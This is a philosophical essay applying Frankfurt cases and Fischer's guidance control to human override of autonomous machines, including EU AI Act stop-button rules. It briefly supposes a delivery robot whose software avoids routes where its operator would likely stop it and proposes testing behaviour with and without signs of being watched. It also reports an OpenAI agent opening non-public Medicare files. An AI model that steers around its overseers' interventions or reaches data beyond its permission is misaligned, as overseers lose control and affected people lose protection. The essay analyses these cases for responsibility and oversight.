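# Frankfurt cases, regulative control and human override of autonomous machines

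## Frankfurt's argument and the two kinds of control

A Frankfurt case is a story in which a person acts on their own, but a backup that never intervenes would otherwise have made them do the same thing. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published the best-known one in 1969 to argue that people can deserve praise or blame for an act even when they could not have done anything else. Philosophers have debated such stories ever since, mostly in connection with free will. The stories are also relevant to autonomous machines, because many of these work under a human override, which is a person's standing power to stop the machine or replace its action while it operates. An override that nobody uses during an episode looks much like the backup in a Frankfurt case. How far the resemblance goes depends on Frankfurt's argument and on the kind of control it leaves to the one who acts.

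### Responsibility, determinism and alternatives

In this debate, being morally responsible for something means being open to praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) follows P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 tied responsibility to the attitudes people take toward one another, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. On this view, a responsible person is someone toward whom these attitudes are fitting. Other philosophers think of responsibility as having a kind of moral record, or as owing others an explanation. John Martin Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) sets out these options without choosing among them, because he intends his conditions for responsibility to fit any of them.

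It long seemed beyond dispute that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt named this condition the principle of alternate possibilities; later writers mostly say "alternative" and shorten the name to PAP. Everyday judgments appear to support it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt steals John's lunch, and people would normally blame him. If a bully forced Kurt to do it, or a neurological disorder compelled him, blame seems out of place, and the obvious explanation is that he had no alternative. PAP is only one of several requirements for responsibility. If Kurt reasonably mistook John's lunch for his own, he could have left it alone, but he is not to blame because he didn't know it was John's.

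PAP becomes troubling when it meets determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, there is exactly one possible future. The argument from there to the end of responsibility takes three lines:

1. A person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise (PAP).
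2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything.

Philosophers who accept this conclusion are incompatibilists about responsibility and determinism, and those who reject it are compatibilists.

The main support for line 2 is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen named and put in its best-known form. If determinism is true, what a person does today follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before that person's birth. Nobody can do anything about the distant past or the laws, so nobody can do anything about what follows from the two together, including what people do today. The argument relies on the rule that if nobody can do anything about one fact, and nobody can do anything about its leading to another, then nobody can do anything about the other. The rule is most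 plausible in cases like an asteroid strike. If no one can prevent an asteroid from striking the Earth, and no one can prevent such a strike from ending all life, then no one can prevent the end of all life. Critics have found fault with the rule as van Inwagen first stated it, and he later revised it.

Compatibilists traditionally disputed line 2 by reading "she could have done otherwise" to mean only that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. According to *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, a journal article on the dispute, line 2 was enormously controversial, but hardly anyone challenged line 1, PAP itself, before Frankfurt did.

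### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, challenged line 1. He suspected that PAP gets its appeal from a different and much safer idea, that coercion excuses, so he began with threats. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. Whether the threat excuses him depends on what moved him. If he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from terror alone, he is not responsible for the act. If he is so stubborn that no threat could sway him, he remains responsible, but he also had alternatives, so he poses no problem for PAP. Frankfurt wanted a case in between, where Jones would have given in to the threat if necessary but in fact acts entirely on his earlier decision. This Jones seems as responsible as if no one had threatened him.

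A defender of PAP can reply that this Jones could still have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt changed the story so that this reply no longer applied, without assessing how strong it was.

In the new story, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black will go to great lengths to get his way, but he would rather not intervene unnecessarily. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him both decide on the act and perform it. Otherwise Black will do nothing. Frankfurt deliberately left Black's method open. It might be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers with their own theory of what "could have done otherwise" means may choose whatever method would remove Jones's alternatives in their sense. Jones decides for his own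 reasons to do exactly what Black wants, and does it, so Black does not intervene.

Frankfurt's argument against PAP depends on that last detail. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. Yet Frankfurt held that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Anyone who accepts both judgments has to give up PAP.

Frankfurt supported the second judgment with a reason as well as an intuition. Without Black, Jones would have weighed the same considerations, reached the same decision and performed the same act. Black's readiness to intervene therefore explains nothing about what Jones did, and Frankfurt thought it "quite gratuitous" to give weight to such a fact in judging him. He granted that it is still up to Jones whether he acts on his own or through Black's intervention, but the act is the same either way.

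In a footnote, Frankfurt gave Black a way of knowing when to step in. Suppose Jones has often faced this choice, and his face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. The twitch is a prior sign of his decision. This requires some causal link between Jones's state when he twitches and his later decision, though Frankfurt pointed out that nothing need determine the twitch itself. Critics later raised a dilemma for such cases that depends on how tight that link is. Another footnote allows a machine programmed to do what Black does, or even blind natural forces, to take Black's place. Fischer called whatever fills Black's role the counterfactual intervener. Human override reverses the roles of person and machine, since the machine acts and the person waits in the background.

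Frankfurt also had to explain why "I couldn't have done otherwise" so often works as an excuse. He answered that listeners take the speaker to be explaining why they acted. Jones could not honestly use Black as an excuse, because Black played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt therefore proposed replacing PAP with the narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Without the word "only", an incompatibilist could revive the three-line argument by saying that every act in a deterministic world happens because of causes that rule out any alternative. Under the narrower principle, a person who had no alternative can still be responsible if they acted as they did because they really wanted to.

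A fact that plays no part in causing an action may still affect the agent's responsibility, which complicates the lesson of the Jones story. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, borrows David Palmer's formulation that if a fact is irrelevant to the correct causal explanation of what a person did, it is irrelevant to the person's responsibility. Taken broadly, this principle has counterexamples. In one, by Carolina Sartorio, an agent who wants a man dead sends a runaway train onto a side track that rejoins the main line just before the spot where the man is tied to the rails. The agent believes that a gap in the main track would otherwise have derailed the train. If the gap exists, he is responsible for the death. If someone has repaired it without his knowledge, the man would have died whatever the agent did. The agent then seems answerable for his bad intention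 but not for the death, even though the repaired rails play no part in how the train reached the man.

Fischer responds by narrowing the principle. On his version, an idle fact may change how much blame a person deserves, or what exactly they deserve it for, but it cannot settle whether they are responsible for anything at all. The train case does not refute this version. But it is weaker than Frankfurt's claim that Jones's responsibility for that very act stays the same, so a defender of Frankfurt must still rely partly on the intuition about Jones.

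### Guidance control and regulative control

If Jones is responsible without having alternatives, then responsibility must require a kind of control that does not consist in having them. Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of this control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. In one of their examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and her instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to make the car go right. The instructor does nothing, and the car goes right because Sally steers it there.

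Sally has guidance control of the car because the turn comes from her, through her own working judgment. She lacks regulative control, which includes the power to do something else instead, because she could not have made the car go left. An ordinary driver has both, so people seldom notice that someone can have guidance control without regulative control. A driver whose arm jerks the wheel in a spasm has neither over that turn, even though the driver's body caused it. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) describes the same kind of lesson with himself as the learner and writes, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car."

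The driving lesson is simpler than the case of Jones and Black, and it proves less. The instructor can determine where the car goes but not what Sally decides, so she could still have decided to go left and tried to do so. A defender of PAP can say that her responsibility rests on those options. Fischer concedes this point about two similar cases, a car with an undetected steering fault and John Locke's story of a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Frankfurt added an intervener who can act before the decision is made, so that the agent cannot even decide otherwise. The lesson therefore shows what the two kinds of control are, but the argument against PAP has to come from stories like Black's.

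Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. The act must come from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons, and that mechanism must be the agent's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the act came about.

The test for responsiveness starts with how Sally actually came to turn right. She looked at the road, thought about where she was going, and chose. We hold that way of deciding and the laws of nature fixed, and change the reasons she has. If there were a barrier across the right-hand road, or an injured cyclist in it, would Sally, deciding in the same way, see the reason to go left and act on it?

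Responsiveness to reasons can be defined more loosely or more strictly. Weak responsiveness requires only that in some possible scenario the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Strong responsiveness requires that, if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognize it and act on it. This is too strict a condition for responsibility, because people who see the better course but take the worse one out of weakness don't meet it, nor do plainly bad people, and neither group should escape blame for that reason. Fischer's standard, moderate responsiveness, lies between the two because he separates recognizing reasons from acting on them. The agent must recognize reasons, including moral ones, in a minimally coherent pattern, but need only be capable of acting on such a reason in some scenario. A driver who would see a reason to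 brake for one child in the road but none to brake for two would presumably fail the recognition requirement, even if fully able to brake.

This condition explains many familiar excuses without reference to whether the person could have done otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a person with agoraphobia who sees every reason to go out and help someone in the street, but whose phobia keeps him from acting on those reasons. Potent drugs and direct manipulation of the brain excuse people on similar grounds.

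Sally's decision passes the test. The car's going right is an event outside her body, and for such consequences Fischer also requires that the outcome be sensitive to the bodily movement that produced it. In testing this, Fischer leaves out every "triggering event" that did not actually happen, meaning any event that would have started its own causal chain to the same outcome. Had Sally turned the wheel left, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to steer the car right. Because the instructor never intervened, the test leaves this out, and turning the wheel left then takes the car left. Sally therefore has guidance control of where the car goes as well as of what she decides. Had the instructor really taken over, a different process would have moved the car, and Sally would not have had guidance control of where it went.

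Much therefore depends on what counts as the same mechanism or process. Fischer admits that he has no general criterion. He relies on clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary deliberation and electrodes in the brain, and expects that where it is unclear whether the mechanism is the same, responsibility will be unclear too.

Responsiveness alone is not enough, because a manipulator could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that the person still responded sensibly to reasons, but in the way the manipulator had designed. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them morally because of those effects. These beliefs must also be based on the person's evidence in an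 appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The toss is random, but the person knowingly chose to rely on it and so cannot shift the blame to the coin. Ownership is the more disputed of the two conditions. Fischer reports that many philosophers resist defining it by what agents believe about themselves, and he says that he could, if necessary, drop that part and keep his main claims.

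### The actual sequence and semicompatibilism

Both conditions concern the chain of events that really led to the act, which Fischer calls the actual sequence. On his actual-sequence view, responsibility depends on the features of that chain and not on whether other paths were open. The test for responsiveness does refer to scenarios that never happen, but Fischer answers that these only reveal a property the actual mechanism already has, so they do not make responsibility depend on alternatives. A wineglass packed in foam cannot break, but it is still fragile in the sense that glass of that kind would break if struck without the foam. Sally's judgment is responsive to reasons in the same way, although the instructor would have stopped it from having its usual effect.

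This leads Fischer to what he calls semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, whether or not it is compatible with the ability to do otherwise. A semicompatibilist can accept the consequence argument in full and grant that determinism may well take away regulative control. Line 3 still does not follow, because responsibility requires only guidance control, and a deterministic mechanism can respond to reasons. Part of the appeal for Fischer is that people's responsibility then does not depend on whether physics is deterministic. If scientists found that the basic laws hold with certainty rather than with a probability of 99 percent, nobody would have to stop praising and blaming people. He presents this as a feature a good theory should have, not as evidence that his theory is true.

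Frankfurt's case does not by itself establish semicompatibilism. Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an article that shares its title with the later book, that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require alternatives and still hold that determinism rules it out. Determinism might do so directly, for instance because the ultimate sources of an act would then lie outside the person. Philosophers call this position source incompatibilism. Fischer says he has since examined the reasons for thinking that determinism directly threatens responsibility and found none of them good, but this is a further argument, which a reader who accepts everything Frankfurt said about Jones may still reject.

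Frankfurt's argument remains contested even among philosophers who share his compatibilism. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, calls his strategy for defending compatibilism a bad one. Fischer allows that the cases strongly suggest his conclusion without entailing it, and he doubts that any thought experiment could do more on so large a question. Despite this dispute, the theory has been used in engineering ethics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate about responsibility, but they start from Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to explain meaningful human control, the requirement that humans keep the kind of control over a machine that makes them responsible for what it does. They developed their account for autonomous weapons and began to extend it to self-driving cars.

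## When an unused human override works like Frankfurt's intervener

An unused override fits Frankfurt's story if the machine is in Jones's position and the overseer is in Black's, ready to step in if the machine is about to do something else. If the cases are similar enough, what Frankfurt concluded about Jones also applies to the machine. It could not have done otherwise, and the overseer's readiness to step in does not reduce the praise or blame due for what it did.

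Jones is a person, however, and it is doubtful whether a machine can deserve praise or blame. Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, holds that present systems are not properly agents. They execute deterministic or probabilistic processes, and he calls the results "action-outputs". On this view, saying that a machine decides something is only shorthand for saying that its process produces a particular output. Most of the comparison still holds, because whether the machine had alternatives and whether the overseer contributed to what it did are questions about causes. If machines cannot deserve praise or blame, it belongs to the people who built or deployed them.

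Frankfurt's argument relies on four features of Black: he plays no part in what actually happens, he would certainly succeed if he stepped in, he would step in before Jones had decided, and he would make Jones himself perform the act that Black wanted. Human overrides have these features to very different degrees, partly because overseers have different powers.

### Kinds of override

Wood follows military usage in classifying systems by the human's role. A human in the loop takes a direct part in the system's decisions, for instance by pressing a button to release each weapon. A human on the loop keeps "persistent override power" over the system, which carries out its task without needing input. When the human is off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after deployment.

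Only a human on the loop can be in the position of Black, Frankfurt's intervener. An officer in the loop has to press a button before the weapon fires, so the officer is part of the actual sequence that leads to firing even when everything goes to plan. When humans are off the loop, nobody is standing by to intervene. Wood argues that limits on targets and operations can still give the deployer control in that case, but the deployer sets those limits in advance.

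Being on the loop is not enough to put someone in Black's position, because Frankfurt's Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do. Wood points out that a person may have the power to intervene and still understand the machine or the situation too poorly to control it meaningfully.

The overseer's powers also matter. Some overrides only stop the machine, while others replace its action with a different one. In the second kind, the overseer either takes over the controls or gives the machine a new command to carry out.

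| Override | What the overseer would do if the machine went wrong | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | Refuse approval | The machine does not act |
| Stop button | Halt the machine | The machine does nothing more |
| Takeover | Work the controls in the machine's place | The overseer performs the wanted act |
| Corrected command | Replace the machine's instruction | The machine performs the wanted act |

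The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the European Union's AI Act on several of these powers. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide not to use the system in any particular situation, disregard, override or reverse its output, and intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The button only stops the machine, while overriding or reversing an output allows a different result. The article also puts humans in the loop for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Those people are among the causes of whatever the deployer does next, so they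 cannot be counterparts of Black.

The stop-button duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, delays it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the EU product legislation listed in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

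### An overseer who plays no part

An overseer can influence a machine without touching the controls. When that happens, the parallel with Black fails, because Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did.

A machine may take into account how its overseer is likely to act. Suppose a delivery robot's software estimates how likely the operator is to stop the robot on each route, and picks the route on which the robot is most likely to arrive. If the robot takes a longer route because the operator would probably have stopped it on the short one, the operator's readiness to intervene helps cause the choice. The robot then resembles the Jones who acts from fear of a threat.

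Information about the overseer has this effect only if it influences the output. Frankfurt's in-between Jones knew about the threat and still acted entirely on his earlier decision. Engineers could check for influence by running the software in the same situation with and without signs that someone is watching, and comparing what it does, over many runs if the software has a random element. If the results match, the overseer was idle in Frankfurt's sense.

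An override can also affect a machine's behavior more slowly, through training. Suppose that operators have stopped a self-driving car a thousand times for passing cyclists too closely, and that engineers have used the records of those stops to train the car to leave more room. Tonight the car passes a cyclist at a safe distance and the operator does nothing. The car would have steered the same way if the override had been disconnected for the evening, so the operator plays no part in how it passes this cyclist. But the earlier stops explain much of why the car steers as it does.

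For the single episode, then, the comparison with Jones still holds. A person whose parents corrected him for years can do the right thing on his own while they watch. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, past correction bears on ownership, the condition that the mechanism behind the act be the agent's own. But because of training, we can't infer that human oversight as a whole is irrelevant to the machine's behaviour. Frankfurt ignored Black because Black explained nothing about what Jones did, whereas human oversight supplied the data the machine was trained on.

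### An overseer who cannot fail

Unlike Black, who always gets his way, human overseers sometimes fail. If an overseer notices 90 percent of a machine's deviations and acts in time on 80 percent of those, the overseer stops 72 percent of all deviations (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Out of every 100 deviations, 10 go unnoticed and 18 are noticed but get a late response or none, so 28 remain open to the machine.

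PAP does not require an alternative to be likely. If there was a real chance that a deviation would have gone through, the machine could have done otherwise, and its case is not a counterexample to PAP. A second overseer with the same rates would reduce the open share to 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 percent, but only if the two overseers' lapses were independent. That is unlikely if they watch the same screen and tire at the same hour.

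An average can also hide cases in which the comparison does hold. Suppose that 60 of the 100 deviations are slow and easy to see, and the overseer stops all of them, while the other 40 are fast or hidden, and the overseer stops 12. The total is still 72. The machine had no way of carrying out the slow deviations, just as in Frankfurt's story, but it had a 70 percent chance of carrying out each of the others. Whether an override resembles Black therefore depends on the particular alternative, and the overall success rate alone does not show this. Some failures also do not depend on how quickly operators react. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No override could have come in time, because the company spotted the activity only in August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI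 took ‘way too long’*.

A different objection would apply even to an overseer with a perfect record. Joseph de la Torre Dwyer argues in *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* (*Philosophia*) that the intervener in the classic cases lacks agency. He illustrates this with finite state machines, which are models with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

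A small diagram of this type shows the problem. It starts at the moment before Jones's decision. One arrow leads from there to "Jones does X" and another to "Jones shows signs of not doing X". The second state leads to "Black steps in", which leads only to "Jones does X". Every path ends in X, as Frankfurt needs, but only because Black has a single arrow at each point and so cannot hesitate, relent or change his mind. If he gets a second arrow, for letting Jones refrain from X, there is a path on which Jones does not do X. De la Torre Dwyer concludes that restoring Black's agency also restores Jones's alternatives.

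The classic cases target the leeway incompatibilist, who holds that responsibility requires alternatives and that determinism would remove them. De la Torre Dwyer argues that the models behind the cases do not fit this opponent's beliefs, because a leeway incompatibilist should not accept a Black who is an agent but has no alternatives of his own. A compatibilist can still call Black an agent even if he is so firmly resolved to step in that he would never take the path on which he relents. Frankfurt also allowed a machine to fill Black's role, and a machine does not need agency.

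That last reply is not available for a human override, because replacing the overseer with an automatic cut-off removes the human. A cut-off that triggers every time the machine crosses a line is much closer to Black than an attentive operator is. But Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide what to do "in any particular situation". People value human oversight partly for this discretion, which also makes the intervention uncertain.

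An unreliable override does not undermine the view that the machine acted through its own process. If Jones is responsible despite a Black who never fails, then he is surely also responsible despite a Black who fails 28 percent of the time. But the unreliability does weaken the Frankfurt case as an argument against PAP.

### Stepping in before or after the decision

Kadri Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* distinguishes two ways of ensuring that someone does what you want. A conditional intervener reacts when the person begins to do something else, or even begins to choose it. A counterfactual intervener reacts earlier, to a reliable sign of what the person would otherwise choose, such as a blush, a twitch or an event days before. Fischer uses "counterfactual" more broadly, so "early intervention" is a less confusing name for the second method.

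Early and conditional interveners differ in what triggers them, though both may use the same means, such as threats or direct manipulation of the brain. A conditional intervener may be able to predict the person's choices but does not rely on the predictions. Frankfurt's Black is an early intervener because he acts once it is clear that Jones is going to decide on something other than what Black wants. In the first published reply to Frankfurt, David Blumenfeld made the intervention conditional by changing the story so that natural forces would react to a flush caused by the person's decision. Later writers used both versions, and some combined them, without noting the difference.

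Most human overrides are conditional. An operator takes the wheel if the car starts to drift, or rejects a program's output after reading it. Vihvelin finds the same structure in John Locke's story of the man in the locked room, because the door stops him only if he tries to leave. In a variant, the door is unlocked and a jailer, who is in effect a human override, stands ready to lock it as soon as the prisoner moves towards it.

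The distinction matters because PAP is ambiguous. Vihvelin reads PAP as requiring that a responsible person could have done something otherwise, if only by making a different choice. A more demanding principle says that a person is responsible for doing X only if they could have avoided doing X. Conditional intervention refutes the more demanding principle. For example, if someone had been standing by to make John Wilkes Booth shoot Lincoln in case he changed his mind, Booth would still be responsible for the killing. But this doesn't refute PAP, because Booth could still have begun to choose differently. Likewise, a machine under a reliable conditional override can begin to deviate but cannot complete the deviation.

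Some overseers intervene before the machine has decided anything. For example, an operator who knows that a certain vehicle always misreads a junction in fog may take over when the fog comes in. Showing the operator the vehicle's planned route doesn't allow such early intervention, because the vehicle has already chosen the route by then. Looking inside the program for a prior sign of its choice raises further problems, which depend on whether the program is deterministic.

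Jones may still have an alternative even if Black would intervene early. If Black had intervened, the events leading up to Jones's act would have been different, so it was at least up to Jones whether he did X by himself or because of Black. Defenders of PAP say this difference is the alternative that responsibility requires. Fischer calls such differences flickers of freedom and argues that an alternative must be robust, meaning substantial enough to help support a judgment that someone is responsible. A blush that occurs before Jones has begun to decide is not an action, and Fischer finds it hard to see how the mere possibility of a different blush could make Jones responsible.

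A conditional override usually leaves the machine an alternative more substantial than a blush. If the car's route planner turns towards the kerb and the operator corrects it a second later, the planner had already settled on the wrong move. A human driver who did the same would have made a bad choice and tried to carry it out, and people do blame one another for attempts, so this looks like a robust alternative. If a gust of wind pushed the car sideways instead, the drift would have no more to do with the car's choices than a blush has to do with Jones's. So the machine has a robust alternative if the override catches deviations late, but a flicker at most if it catches them at the earliest sign.

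Steward (2022), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, argues that to act at all is to exercise a power that could have gone either way, so Jones could have done otherwise simply because he acted. Her view is a problem for the comparison with machines, because an idle overseer does not remove this power from a machine that has it. A machine that lacks the power does not act in her sense, so it is not a counterpart of Jones. A follower of Frankfurt will answer that she has built alternatives into the notion of action, which is what his story calls into question.

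Vihvelin rejects the assumption that an intervener can remove someone's ability to choose otherwise merely by being ready to act before the choice. In her example, someone bets that a fair coin will land heads in the evening. The bettor has a friend, also called Black, who can tell in the morning how the coin will land. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin so that it must land heads. Today he foresees heads and does nothing, and the coin lands heads. Vihvelin argues that the bet was fair, because nobody interfered and the objective chance of tails was still one half. The coin will never land tails while Black is around, but it could have on the evenings when he did nothing. In the same way, Jones is able to choose otherwise when Black has not intervened, even though Jones never will.

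An obvious objection is that the coin could not have landed tails, because Black would have fixed it if it had been about to. Vihvelin compares this to arguing that I would have survived jumping off this bridge, because if I had jumped I would have arranged to wear a parachute, and with a parachute I would have survived. Both arguments chain together "if" statements about what did not happen, and such chains are generally invalid.

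The argument depends on what one holds fixed when asking whether the coin could have landed tails. Vihvelin holds fixed the laws of nature and the facts about the coin and its surroundings just before the toss, and concludes that it could have. Someone who also holds fixed Black's foresight and intentions concludes that it could not, which Vihvelin thinks leads to fatalism, the view that nothing could happen differently from how it does. A safety engineer can accept Vihvelin's point about the coin and still need to ask whether the machine could have completed a harmful act with this overseer on duty.

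If Vihvelin is right, an ordinary operator on the loop removes more alternatives than Frankfurt's Black does. The operator monitors the machine throughout and would resist any deviation once it began, so a fully reliable operator would leave the machine unable to complete one. If Black checks for a sign, finds none and leaves, he removes no alternatives. But neither of them deprives the agent of every alternative, so Vihvelin concludes that PAP survives both kinds of case.

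### The same act by the same agent

Black would have made Jones decide on the act and do it, as well as preventing him from doing something else. A stop button can prevent an act, but it would not make the machine do a particular act instead. Suppose that a warehouse crane sets a load down in the marked bay while an operator watches with a hand near the button. If the operator is reliable, the crane could not have dropped the load on the walkway. But it could have halted with the load in the air, so setting the load down in the bay was avoidable.

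A stop button works more like Black, Frankfurt's intervener, when the operator wants the machine to hold back. If an autonomous weapon does not fire at a convoy, and the operator would have stopped it had it tried, then it would not have fired either way. Even so, a weapon that the operator stops has not itself held back.

When the overseer takes over the controls, the result may be the same but someone else brings it about, as in Sally's driving lesson. Because Fischer's test for outcomes excludes interventions that did not happen, an idle operator with a second set of controls does not deprive the machine of guidance control over where the car goes. Whether the machine's own process meets the other conditions for guidance control is a separate question.

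A corrected command is the closest match to Frankfurt's intervener. Say a warehouse robot is about to take a pallet to bay 4, and its operator changes the destination to bay 7. The robot then takes the pallet to bay 7, exactly as it would have done if it had picked bay 7 itself. The same machine performs the same act, but it follows an instruction instead of selecting a destination. Frankfurt's story also replaces one process with another, and the problem there is arguably worse. If Black moves Jones's limbs by manipulating his nerves, it is questionable whether the movement is something Jones does, whereas a robot that follows an instruction is still working normally.

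### Credit and blame

Black wants one particular act from Jones. Overseers usually have no such wish. They let the machine do whatever it does as long as it stays within acceptable limits, and this suggests an argument that the comparison matters for credit and hardly ever for blame. The argument does not come from a published source. It is an inference from Frankfurt's story and the purpose of overrides, and it runs as follows:

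1. An overseer steps in only against unacceptable acts and lets every acceptable one pass.
2. So when the machine behaves well under a reliable overseer, it could not have completed any unacceptable act instead.
3. When the machine does harm and no override comes, the overseer would not have blocked an acceptable act. As far as the override is concerned, the machine's acceptable alternatives were open.
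4. Frankfurt's argument is about agents who had no alternative. So an unused override can put a machine in Jones's position when it behaves well, but hardly ever when it does harm.

If the crane lowers its load safely, someone may ask whether it deserves any credit, since the operator would have stopped it from doing anything dangerous. Frankfurt's answer is that the operator's presence does not explain the safe landing, so the credit belongs wherever it would have without the operator. If the crane drops its load on the walkway while the operator is looking elsewhere, Frankfurt's argument isn't needed to assign responsibility. The marked bay was free and the operator would have let the crane use it, so the people accountable for the crane cannot claim that the override left it no choice.

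Frankfurt cases are mostly about blame because Black, the intervener, usually wants a murder. If the intervener is instead an overseer who wants safe operation, the question becomes who deserves credit.

Even so, the comparison bears on credit only if one thinks that deserving credit for avoiding harm requires having been able to cause it. The overseer blocks only unacceptable alternatives. The crane could have used a different free bay or waited, so it could have done otherwise in PAP's plain sense, but it could not have carried out a dangerous action. With the overseer who stops 72 percent of deviations, it could have done so in some cases. And because operators mostly react to actions already under way, the crane could always have started a dangerous one.

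Frankfurt's argument can help us interpret safety records. A crane that completed a thousand harmless lifts without intervention behaved safely through its own process. Another crane may have completed as many harmless lifts because its operator stopped it forty times. If we counted only accidents, we would credit both equally. Frankfurt's argument supports crediting a machine for good behaviour under an override only if the override was never used.

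The part about blame has exceptions. Suppose the operator has orders to halt the crane whenever it leaves its planned path, and a worker steps into that path where the crane could avoid him only by swinging to the side. The crane keeps to its path and hits him. If the operator would have halted any swing as it began, and the halted load would also have hit the worker, then the override removed the only safe alternative. Frankfurt's question now arises about the harm, because the crane's own process led to a collision that the override had made unavoidable.

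Weapons are a harder case for the argument, because its first premise assumes that what the overseer finds acceptable really is acceptable. An operator who wants a target destroyed, rightly or wrongly, may be ready to order the strike if the system does not begin it. If the system then attacks by its own process and the attack is unlawful, the operator is in exactly Black's position, idle but prepared to bring about the same wrong through the same machine. The claim that unused overrides hardly ever bear on blame is plausible for cranes and cars, whose overseers do not want to cause harm, but much weaker for machines whose purpose is to cause it.

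## Alternative possibilities in deterministic and randomly sampled systems

An overseer who wants to act before a machine decides needs a prior sign, like the twitch in Jones's face. Frankfurt required only some causal link between Jones's state at that moment and his later decision. In 1985 Robert Kane argued that no such link makes Frankfurt's example work, because a strict link gives Frankfurt's opponents a reason to deny that Jones is responsible, and a loose one leaves Jones an alternative. David Widerker and Carl Ginet published versions of this argument in the mid-1990s, and philosophers now call it the dilemma defense of PAP. Engineers can partly choose whether a machine has a strict or a loose link, since a program can compute its output in a fixed way or draw it at random.

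### The dilemma

Cain (2014), in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, sets out Widerker's version with a blush as the sign. Jones blushes, and a little later he decides on his own to kill Smith. If he had not blushed, Black's device would have made him decide on the killing. The objection to this story runs as follows:

1. Black's device stays idle only because Jones has blushed.
2. Either the blush shows that conditions sufficient to cause the decision are already in place, or it does not.
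3. If it does, something determined Jones's decision before he made it. An incompatibilist thinks that nobody is responsible for such a decision, so a follower of Frankfurt who simply declares Jones responsible is assuming what is in dispute.
4. If it does not, Jones could have blushed and still decided to spare Smith, so he may well have had an alternative.
5. Either way, the story does not give us a person who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

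Step 3 is the deterministic horn of the dilemma and step 4 is the indeterministic horn.

Kane's version depends on when Black acts. If nothing settles Jones's choice until he makes it, Black can't wait to see the choice and still change it. To be sure of getting the choice he wants, Black has to act in advance, and then Black is responsible for the choice instead of Jones.

Suppose that the killing is certain once the sign occurs. Ginet considered what Jones could have done about the sign. According to Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, Ginet's dilemma depends on three conditions: Jones could have prevented the sign, he knew how to prevent it, and he knew that the killing would be unpreventable after it. If any of these is false, Jones had no way of avoiding the killing, or none that he knew of, and Ginet denies that he is responsible. If all three are true, Jones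 had an alternative, because he could have prevented the sign.

Cain thinks that philosophers have overrated the objection. Kane supposes that a free choice is undetermined up to the moment it occurs. Cain notes that this could mean either that the choice is not yet settled at any earlier moment, or that the whole history of earlier moments, taken together, does not settle it. If time is continuous, the first can be true without the second.

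Cain shows this with a single atom that moves at random but never jumps. A controller who wants the atom to be at a certain point at noon adopts a rule. When less than a tenth of a second remains, the atom must be within a tenth of a metre of the point; when less than a hundredth remains, it must be within a hundredth of a metre; and so on without end. If the atom ever breaks the rule, the controller uses the time left before noon to move it into place. If the atom never breaks the rule, it must be at the point at noon, because it cannot jump. Yet at every moment before noon, the atom could still have gone elsewhere. The controller has therefore guaranteed the result without intervening, and nothing settled it before noon.

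Cain concludes that Kane's argument works only on the second meaning, which is stronger than what incompatibilists usually require. Widerker's argument avoids this problem, but it only covers cases in which Black can tell from a sign before the decision that he doesn't need to intervene.

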